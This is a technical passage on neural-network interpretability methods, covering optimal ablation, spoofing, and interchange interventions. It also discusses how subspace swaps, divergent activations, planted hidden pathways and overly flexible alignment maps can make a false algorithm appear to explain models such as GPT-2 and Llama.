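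## Optimal ablation and the aim of removing information

Causal scrubbing replaces the activations of components that a hypothesis leaves out with activations the network actually produces. Optimal ablation, the learned constant in the table of baselines, lacks this advantage because its constant may be a state that no input produces. Li and Janson proposed it to measure how much a component matters rather than to test an algorithm.

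### The best performance without a component

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done on a task without a given component. They split this question into four elements:

- Performance means closeness to the full model's own predictions, averaged over the task's inputs. In their circuit experiments, they measure closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
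- The experimenter changes only the component's value and leaves the rest of the model alone.
- The replacement value contains no information about the current input.
- Among the replacements that meet these conditions, the right one harms performance least. If two replacements both remove the component's information and one does more damage, removing the information can't explain the extra damage.

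A total ablation replaces an activation with a value, fixed or random, that is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total. In a partial ablation, the replacement can depend on the input. Examples are adding noise to the original activation and copying an activation from a counterfactual version of the same prompt.

The measure of importance is the ablation loss gap, $\Delta$, which is the ablated model's loss minus the full model's. For a constant $a$, write the expected loss as

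$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big]$$

The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value that minimises $g$. Now take any total ablation, with a replacement $\tilde{a}$ that may be random. Because $\tilde{a}$ is independent of $X$, its expected loss is an average of $g$ over the possible replacements, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{a}}\big[g(\tilde{a})\big] \geq g(a^*)$$

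So no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than ablation with the optimal constant $a^*$. The proof requires the replacement to be independent of the input, since otherwise it could equal the original activation and leave the loss unchanged. In practice, gradient descent only approximates $a^*$.

### Deletion and spoofing

According to Li and Janson, overwriting an activation can impair a model in two ways. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or may conflict with the outputs of other components and produce a state that never occurred in training.

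They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies on one component to distinguish them. Normally it gives the correct label a probability of 1 for each input. If it lost the component's information and split its probability evenly between the two labels, the loss would be $\log 2$, about 0.69. If an experimenter instead copies the component's activation for $x'$ into a run on $x$, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite.

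All total ablations delete all the information the component carries about the input, so any loss beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing. The optimal constant may cause some spoofing too, because there may be no activation that makes the later layers produce an output that reflects uncertainty about the missing information.

In that case, averaging predictions can give a lower loss than any constant. Suppose every possible activation makes the classifier certain of one label or the other. Any constant then has an infinite loss on one of the inputs. But if we average the classifier's predictions over many resampled activations before computing the loss, each label gets a probability of 1/2 and the loss is 0.69. The proof doesn't cover this procedure because it applies to losses computed separately for each replacement.

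### The same swap under the two accounts

In the addition network, copying the first sum from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) should change the answer from 6 to 12. If it does, the swap counts as a success in an interchange test. When we measure a loss gap, the same result counts as damage from spoofing, because the network has treated 1 + 2 as 9 and its answer no longer matches the full model's.

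Optimal ablation measures how important a component is, while interchange interventions test whether the model implements a given algorithm, so the two accounts are compatible. For example, the locations that store the first and second digits could have the same loss gap under optimal ablation, but an interchange test would distinguish them.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for ablations of a model's weights, the effects of patching and ablation depend on generally unrelated quantities, and neither effect limits the other without further assumptions. For example, suppose a model answers "no" when a score is negative, and two components each contribute −0.5. Removing either one leaves the score at −0.5, so the answer is still "no". But if one of them contributes +1 on a source input, copying its activation from that input raises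 the score to +0.5 and changes the answer.

Li and Janson also suggest using learned constants to test more specific claims, such as whether a subspace holds all the relevant information in an activation. A researcher can keep the part of the activation inside the subspace and replace the rest with a learned constant. This would complement DAS, which doesn't show whether the rest of the activation matters.

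To test whether a component sorts inputs into $k$ classes, they propose learning $k$ constants and using whichever gives the lowest loss on each input. This is a weak test of an algorithm, because the choice of constant depends on the correct answer. In a yes-or-no task, two constants are enough for a low loss if one forces "yes" and the other forces "no", whatever the component normally represents. For a stronger test, the hypothesis would have to specify in advance which inputs go with which constant.

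### Loss gaps in the indirect object task

Li and Janson compared six baselines on the IOI task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately. The third column of the table gives the loss gap under optimal ablation as a percentage of the row baseline's gap, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each baseline's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces the names with random distinct ones.

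| Baseline | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from resampling. This is strong evidence against treating those loss gaps as measures of lost information.

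Counterfactual ablation has a correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation, the highest of any baseline. Li and Janson expected this, since they think a well-designed counterfactual also limits spoofing. But the two methods agree much more on how components rank than on how large their effects are. The average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, although the two are close for the median component, so a minority of components must differ greatly. These may be components that carry names, since a counterfactual activation can promote a wrong name, while a constant can avoid favouring any name.

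### Circuits with learned constants

When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the best constant for one component depends on which other connections remain. Search methods that remove connections one at a time would have to relearn the constants after every step. Li and Janson therefore developed Uniform Gradient Sampling, which learns the probability that each connection belongs to the circuit. During training, it keeps some connections, cuts others and gives the rest a random blend of the real signal and the replacement constant. The gradient with respect to each blend estimates how much that connection matters, and the method trains the constants at the same time.

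*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* compared circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. When learned constants replaced activations outside the circuit, the best circuit's loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual activations, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

Li and Janson also compared these circuits with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. With learned constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the handmade IOI circuit. With the other baselines, circuits smaller than the handmade one had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of learned constants, because the handmade circuits came from careful study and probably contain the important components. The gap could instead be smaller because the constants compensate for whatever the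 handmade circuits lack.

To check whether the constants could make any circuit work, they tested random circuits of 400 to 500 connections. After they briefly trained the constants, these circuits had an average loss of 2.72 on IOI, compared with 0.18 for an optimised circuit. So the constants can't create the behaviour from unrelated parts, but they could still improve a circuit that is nearly adequate.

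*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. With learned constants, the handmade IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 on nearly every prompt that GPT-2 got right, but on only 10.0% of those it got wrong. With mean ablation, the circuit matched 15.2% of the mistakes. With resample ablation, it matched 40.6%, but agreement on the prompts GPT-2 got right fell to about 91%.

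With only two possible answers, the circuit gave the right answer whenever it failed to reproduce a mistake. GPT-2 was wrong on just 884 of 100,000 prompts, so its mistakes had little effect on the average loss that the constants are chosen to minimise. The missing information was in the components outside the circuit. When Zhang and colleagues restored the outputs of selected heads at particular positions and used means for the rest, the share of mistakes reproduced rose from 14% to 75%.

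Results were mixed on a second task, completing the documentation of a Python function, where the model was wrong on 35% of the prompts. With learned constants instead of means, the handmade circuit reproduced more of the model's mistakes (42.5%, up from 35.8%), but two of the three automatically found circuits reproduced fewer. A low average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains the causes of individual answers.

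Other baselines can also rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits whose performance on new prompts was known. In one set of comparisons on a task about choosing a later year, faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher 4.4% of the time with resampling and 53.4% of the time with zeros.

In the MIB benchmark, learned constants generally led to worse circuits than counterfactual activations. This comparison favours counterfactual activations, because the benchmark also uses them to score circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which describes an entry to the benchmark's competition, reports that counterfactual replacement beat ablation in GPT-2 small but made no significant difference in Qwen-2.5.

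### What a learned constant stands for

A learned constant is assigned a value in the hypothesised algorithm only if some input produces it. Even then, that value may not mean "no information". In the hierarchical equality network, for example, the best constant can stand for False.

Li and Janson argue that requiring familiar internal states is too strict. The activations in a network nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement, even one copied from a real input, creates an unfamiliar combination. The combination does no harm if later layers treat the old and new values alike. This is a good reason not to reject a constant just for being unfamiliar, but it doesn't give the constant a meaning in the algorithm.

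Dropout sets random components to zero during training, so the network learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. But Li and Janson point out that training with dropout changes the network under study and encourages it to spread the same computation over many components.

The search for a harmless constant may also find one that activates a mechanism the intact model does not use. Li and Janson acknowledge this, though they doubt that a model would keep many dormant mechanisms for a complex task. The network in the earlier example normally uses M1 and M2 but switches to M3 when M2 is silent. Gradient descent would tend to find the value that silences M2, and M2's loss gap would be close to zero. That correctly answers Li and Janson's question, because the network can do equally well without M2, but it would be wrong to conclude that the intact network doesn't use M2.

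*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation for the apparent backup heads in the IOI circuit. Some of these heads counteract the ablated component in the intact model, and they do so less once it is ablated. The size of this effect depends on the replacement value and differs between pairs of prompts, so it doesn't measure the loss of information alone. The analysis covers zeros, means and resampling, but it should also apply to learned constants, since each is a fixed value.

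### Where counterfactual pairs run out

Counterfactual ablation can understate a component's importance because the copied activation may still contain useful information about the input. In the IOI task, for instance, changing the names in the prompt barely changes the signal from a head that tracks sentence structure, so the head's loss gap may be small even if the model needs that signal. In an interchange test, by contrast, preserving the sentence structure is desirable.

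Designing the pairs can also be difficult, and Li and Janson give examples. "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more word than "Paris is a city in the country of", so copying activations position by position puts the signal for "a" where "city" should be. Changing the order of two directions, or misspelling a word so that it splits into more tokens, causes the same problem. For a broad claim, such as that certain components play no part in grammar, there may be no suitable pairs.

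The extra word matters less if the researcher has an algorithm and an alignment. The alignment can match "city" in one prompt with "city" in the other, even though their positions differ, and the algorithm determines what the pair should change. A learned constant has a clear advantage for a claim about grammar in general, because such a claim comes with no algorithm of this kind.

Different counterfactual inputs can lead to similar conclusions. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual input for finding circuits that detect repeats in a protein language model. The choice affected the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they revealed.

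Canby et al. (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, also found that interventions meant to erase a property from a language model's internal representations were far less complete than interventions that changed it to a different value. Optimal ablation avoids this problem for a whole component because it replaces the component's output with a constant, which carries no information about the input. But if the component carries several variables, the constant erases them all, so a researcher who wants to remove just one must first find where it is.

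## Swaps that give the right output through the wrong mechanism

A swap can combine real activations into a state that no input produces. The network can then reach the output the algorithm predicts through a mechanism it never uses without intervention. The commuting condition allows this because it compares only the values of variables, not how the network computes them.

### A swap through an idle unit and a silent one

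Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units and returns $x$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit also holds $x$, but the output doesn't depend on that unit, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. A nonzero value in the second unit would affect the output, but the unit is zero on every input, so they call its direction dormant.

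Suppose the algorithm has one variable, which stores the input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What comes from the source | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole vector | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

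The direction in the last row combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. Base and source differ by 4 in the first unit and are equal in the second. The swap adds half of this difference to each of the two units. The second unit is now 2, which contributes 4 to the output, and the third unit still contributes the base's 1, so the output is 5, the same as the source's. The outputs match in this way for any pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%, even though the network never uses the second unit without the intervention.

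No input produces (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5), so a rule against states that no input produces would exclude both swaps, including the swap of the third unit, which does work through the network's own mechanism. Geiger and colleagues' theory allows both, because each group of coordinates, rotated or not, takes its value from a real run.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

The hidden layer of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units, and the MLP's output matrix maps them to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are therefore disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the dimensions at right angles to them form its row space.

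Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the position of the repeated name in the IOI task. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference and how often it flipped the model's answer. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the wrong name's logit became higher than the correct name's.

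| What comes from the source | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction that the Name Movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

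Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a component that does not reach later layers, and copying the entire MLP activation does not help at all. In the residual stream, all three swaps have a similar effect. The direction found there has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the MLP result in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, they used DAS to find MLP directions that changed the model's answers, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they used only the row-space part of each direction or copied the whole activation.

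This may explain why ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing a fact by changing an MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resembled interventions along one direction, and that these interventions almost stopped working without their null-space part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

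They expect similar directions in any MLP that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream. In one test on the IOI task, they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect. A successful swap in such a layer can therefore be very weak evidence of what the MLP learned.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that these directions reflect the network's geometry and are not illusions. A direction that really carries a variable will usually have a part that later layers ignore, because nothing keeps the variation between inputs out of the null space. Comparing a direction with its row-space part could therefore lead researchers to reject good explanations.

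Their example is the third unit of the three-unit network. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the row-space part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using the row-space part in the swap formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction looks like an illusion.

The result depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length, but the swap formula requires a vector of length 1. If we rescale the vector, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it has the opposite effect in this calculation.

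But rescaling doesn't make the test work in this network, because the misleading direction then gives 5 as well. The network has only one output, so its row space is a single line, and both directions have the same row-space part after rescaling. This example can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the row space has up to 768 dimensions and the two learned directions gave very different results.

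Wu and colleagues also say that interchange interventions create only activations that some input can produce. This is true when a researcher copies the whole vector, but copying only a subspace can create a vector that no input produces, such as (3, 2, 1).

A more difficult issue is which description of the network to prefer. Let $p$ and $q$ be the hidden vector's coordinates along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is then

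$$y = \sqrt{2}\,p - \sqrt{2}\,q + h_3 = x - x + x$$

In this description, the network holds three copies of the input, two of which cancel, and the misleading swap changes one of the cancelling copies. Wu and colleagues consider this a legitimate second account of the same computation. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in such a small network. But they find it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components contains features that almost exactly cancel, especially since the effect does not depend on the MLP's trained weights. Their argument seems better for a claim about what the network learned to do.

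Wu and colleagues' other objection is that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in the IOI task. In Alpaca, DAS had reached an IIA of around 85% even on prompts unlike the training prompts, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components share the position signal, so a component whose swap removes almost half of the logit difference matters even if that swap alone cannot change the answer. Wu and colleagues are right that this direction would not have misled a researcher who relied on IIA. Their objection does not apply to factual recall, where the swaps did change answers.

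Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which appeared under the same title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation divergent if it lies outside the distribution that inputs normally produce, and shows that partial swaps almost inevitably create such activations. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. With enough swaps, some points will fall outside nearly any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

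They also measured divergence for three methods in common use:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two classes' average activations.
- Sparse autoencoders rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features, and the researcher puts the rebuilt version into the network.
- Boundless DAS swaps a learned subspace.

All three produced activations that differed from the natural distribution by more than a comparison of natural activations with one another would suggest.

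Divergence is harmless if it doesn't change the result of later computation. If $\psi$ is that computation and $v$ is the change to the activation, this means that $\psi(h + v) = \psi(h)$ for all activations $h$ of interest. The unusual first unit in (1, 0, 5) is an example. Another is a subspace whose value affects the output only through its sign, so a swap can change the value's size if the sign is right. Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. A change in a matrix's null space doesn't affect its output, but it could mislead someone studying the contributions of individual weights.

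Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. Their example has four activations, $a$ to $d$, and a score that indicates class A when it is positive:

$$\begin{aligned} s ={}& \max(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5,\ 0) + \max(b - 0.5,\ 0) \\ &+ \max(a + b - c - d,\ 0) \end{aligned}$$

Inputs in class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs in class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The last term is zero for all of them. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

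Adding this difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives a score of 0.5, which comes entirely from the last term. Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 1) gives 0.25, which comes from the first term, as it does for some real members of class A. The same edit therefore produces the right output for both class B activations, but only the second output comes from a mechanism the network normally uses.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations. In this network, that removes both the false success and the other success, because both edited activations move to the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). That average has a score of 0, so the network does not classify it as class A.

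Divergence can also have a delayed effect. In an extended version of the example, the swap gives the intended answer in some contexts but produces a third class when another input exceeds 0.75. Without the swap, no value of that input below 1 would produce the third class. Testing only in contexts where the swap gives the intended answer would miss this.

Their proposed remedy is an additional training loss for DAS. For each swap, the researcher collects natural activations that already have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce, and averages them to get a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. The total loss for the swapped activation $\hat{h}$ is

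$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \epsilon\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\mathrm{CL}})\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new term. In the Alpaca experiment on price limits, a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, a version applied only to the learned subspaces transferred better to classes outside the training set than ordinary DAS did.

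The loss reduces every kind of divergence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that this makes hidden pathways less likely but does not eliminate them. The target may also be unsuitable, because an average of activations can behave quite differently from the activations themselves.

### Pathways planted in language models

In a trained model, nobody knows which successful swaps used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

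$$a(x) = \max\big(u^\top \tilde{x} - b,\ 0\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to a later MLP and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u^\top \tilde{x}$ on any of the study's prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same, but a swap that pushes further along $u$ activates it. Switching the planted units off after a swap shows whether its success depended on them.

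Liu and Chen tested 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They planted four kinds of pathway. Three push individual units, new or existing, outside their usual range. The fourth keeps every neuron within its usual range but produces an unusual combination of values.

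#### Distance from natural activations

In Liu and Chen's tests, distance from natural activations was a poor way to screen out wrong-mechanism successes. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success is rated more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a related measure based on the local shape of the data scored between 0.21 and 0.46. On the verb task, neither exceeded 0.62. Two other measures at the patched location did better in some cases, but not consistently.

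Scores below 0.5 mean the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking push can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. This is also a reason to doubt that a loss based on distance at the patched location, such as Grant and colleagues', will remove the right cases.

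#### What DAS finds

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with different kinds of pathway. On the pronoun task, the three more visible kinds supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81–100% of DAS's successes, compared with 6–25% for the in-range kind. On the verb task, the visible kinds did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Enlarging a swap caused the same problem. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the unmodified models, then multiplied its changes by up to four in the models with pathways. On the pronoun task, 31–77% of the resulting successes depended mainly on the visible pathways.

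These figures show what an optimiser does when a shortcut is available, but they are little evidence of how often shortcuts exist. Liu and Chen made the pathways strong enough that pushing a unit one standard deviation past its threshold moved the logit difference by about 3. They made the in-range pathways ten times stronger before clipping.

#### A test further downstream

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at the layers after the swap. It reruns the network while clamping each later MLP neuron to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

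$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\mathrm{clamped}})\big)}{\mathrm{median}\,|D_{\mathrm{natural}}|}$$

Here $D$ is the logit difference after the swap. A score above 1 means clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. Unlike distance, the score stays at zero if the divergence has no downstream effect.

The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for the three visible kinds of pathway. These scores are high partly by design, because clamping a new silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is nearly the same operation Liu and Chen used to label the successes. The in-range pathways are the harder case, and for them the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

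A version that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On the pronoun task, it scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. The test also doesn't cover pathways through attention heads, and later layers may compensate for the clamping.

In unmodified models, full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS rarely depended on activity outside the usual range. At most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 for any method, model and task. To look for less obvious routes, Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the main directions in which activations vary. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, none of the resulting successes scored above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, when they excluded only one main direction, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task scored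 above 1.

The Qwen cases are only candidates, since no planted pathway confirms them. The near-zero rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are evidence against visible pathways in those models, but almost no evidence against in-range ones. In models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones.

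### Maps flexible enough to fit a false algorithm

A search can also succeed for the wrong reason if the map between activations and variables is too flexible. Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly general assumptions, researchers can align any network with any algorithm if the map can be any reversible non-linear function.

Suppose the map turns each activation into two coordinates, the variable's value and a label unique to the input. A swap combines the source's value with the base's label. When no input has that combination, the map can translate it back into any unused activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then works as a lookup table, and the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

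Linear maps cannot memorise answers in this way, but *Parasite Features* shows that they can join two unrelated directions. The discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature, and the steering direction changes the output. If the network does not normally use the feature to control that output, an alignment that joins the two directions produces a parasite feature. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case in which the steering direction is dormant and the network ignores the discriminative direction. In general, the network can normally use both directions for separate purposes.

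#### The conditions of the theorem

A linear map can read from one direction and write to another. If the discriminative direction $\psi_D$ and the steering direction $\psi_S$ are at right angles and have length 1, the swap in Sutter and colleagues' proof becomes

$$h = h_b + \langle \psi_D,\ h_s - h_b\rangle\,(\psi_D + \lambda\,\psi_S)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how far the activation moves along $\psi_S$ for each unit of difference between source and base along $\psi_D$. It has to satisfy

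$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D} < \lambda < \frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{spread}}}$$

The quantities are:

- $\delta_D$: each of the two groups of inputs lies at least this far from zero along $\psi_D$, on opposite sides.
- $\delta_S$: an activation beyond this distance from zero along $\psi_S$ determines the output.
- $\varepsilon_{\max}$: the largest distance from zero along $\psi_S$ on real inputs.
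- $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gap}}$: the smallest distance between a real activation and a steering threshold.
- $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{spread}}$: the widest spread within one group along $\psi_D$.

The lower limit ensures that a swap between groups crosses the threshold, and the upper limit ensures that a swap within a group does not. A suitable $\lambda$ exists if the groups are compact and far enough apart. Every swap then gives the algorithm's output, provided that the network gives the algorithm's answers without intervention, as the proof assumes.

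Ordinary DAS restricts the map to rotations, which makes this harder but not impossible. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a small difference. The groups must therefore be further apart, with $\delta_D > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S$, and the spreads within a group along the two directions must add up to less than $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gap}}$.

#### Gender controlling the number of a verb

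Sutter and colleagues tested a deliberately absurd algorithm that uses a singular verb when the subject is a man and a plural verb when the subject is a woman. It continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The test used Pythia-1B and a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, which also allows a linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping one coordinate between sentences about men and women shifted the verb as the false algorithm predicts.

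To see why, they moved activations to different points in the plane of those two coordinates. Sentences with different genders lay apart along one diagonal, while moving along the other changed the verb from singular to plural. When they trained the same kind of map on real subject–verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

An ordinary rotation worked less well than the more flexible map in Pythia, but about as well in GPT-2 Medium. At their best layers in GPT-2 Medium, the rotation and the map shifted the log odds towards the predicted verb by 2.53 and 2.46, respectively.

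Checking ordinary behaviour would expose this false algorithm immediately, because a competent model continues both sentences with "is". The experiment shows that a map can connect unrelated directions, but only a more plausible algorithm could mislead a researcher.

#### The carry in two-digit addition

The carry-one algorithm is more plausible. It gives the right answer to every sum, and Llama-3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, so accuracy alone cannot rule it out. Rotations had failed to align the carry in the MIB benchmark, but Sutter and colleagues used the more flexible map and found an alignment in layer 20 under which swaps changed the answers as the algorithm predicts.

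In the learned plane, the sums again separated by carry along one diagonal, while the answer changed by 10 along the other. Removing this plane left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. This plane therefore contributes little to Llama's addition, unless a redundant copy of the carry compensated for its removal.

In a more persuasive experiment, they trained the same kind of map so that swapping the carry would change the answer by $n$ instead of 10. The swap worked at least 96.6% of the time for every $n$ from 1 to 9. Adding two-digit numbers never involves a carry worth 3 or 7, so success with 10 is no evidence that the model carries the one. Llama could still represent a carry variable in a non-linear form.

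Parasite features can also evade tests that look for unusual activity. The steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, so the swap can produce an activation that occurs naturally, just not on the input in question. Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges might then change little.

### Checks that follow from these cases

Testing on new inputs is not enough to catch these swaps, since all the main examples passed some version of that test. Makelov and colleagues evaluated the MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and Sutter and colleagues also used held-out examples. Ordinary held-out data guards against memorised examples, but not against a parasite feature, which can generalise as well as the two directions it connects. Changing the task or context is a harder test. Grant and colleagues found that greater divergence during training predicted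 lower accuracy on unfamiliar classes, although only on artificial data.

Restricting the map also helps, but no fixed class of maps is safe. Sutter and colleagues do not want to forbid flexible maps, because networks may represent some variables non-linearly. A researcher can instead train the same map, on the same data, to fit algorithms known to be false. If the false algorithms score as well as the proposed one, as the changes of 1 to 9 did in the addition task, the map's success is not evidence for the proposed algorithm.

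Makelov and colleagues recommend swapping in the residual stream, because every earlier component at that token position writes its output there. For swaps in an MLP or an attention head, it can help to compare the learned subspace with the whole component. If swapping the subspace changes the answer but swapping the whole component does not, either the component's effects normally cancel or the subspace swap has activated a dormant pathway.

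Tests of necessity, such as removing the carry subspace, provide evidence that swaps cannot provide. However, redundancy and spoofing can distort these tests, as they can distort other ablations.

Researchers can also build a check into the search. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS when later MLP activations moved away from their natural patterns. On the pronoun task, with the visible pathways present, the share of successes that depended on those pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less useful when they barred DAS from the model's genuine mechanism. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes depended on the planted pathways.

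How much of this checking a study needs depends on what it claims. Liu and Chen accept that hidden pathways may not matter to someone who claims only that a subspace is sufficient to control behaviour. Someone who claims that the network itself computes a variable in that subspace needs evidence about the pathway that produces the output, as well as the output itself.
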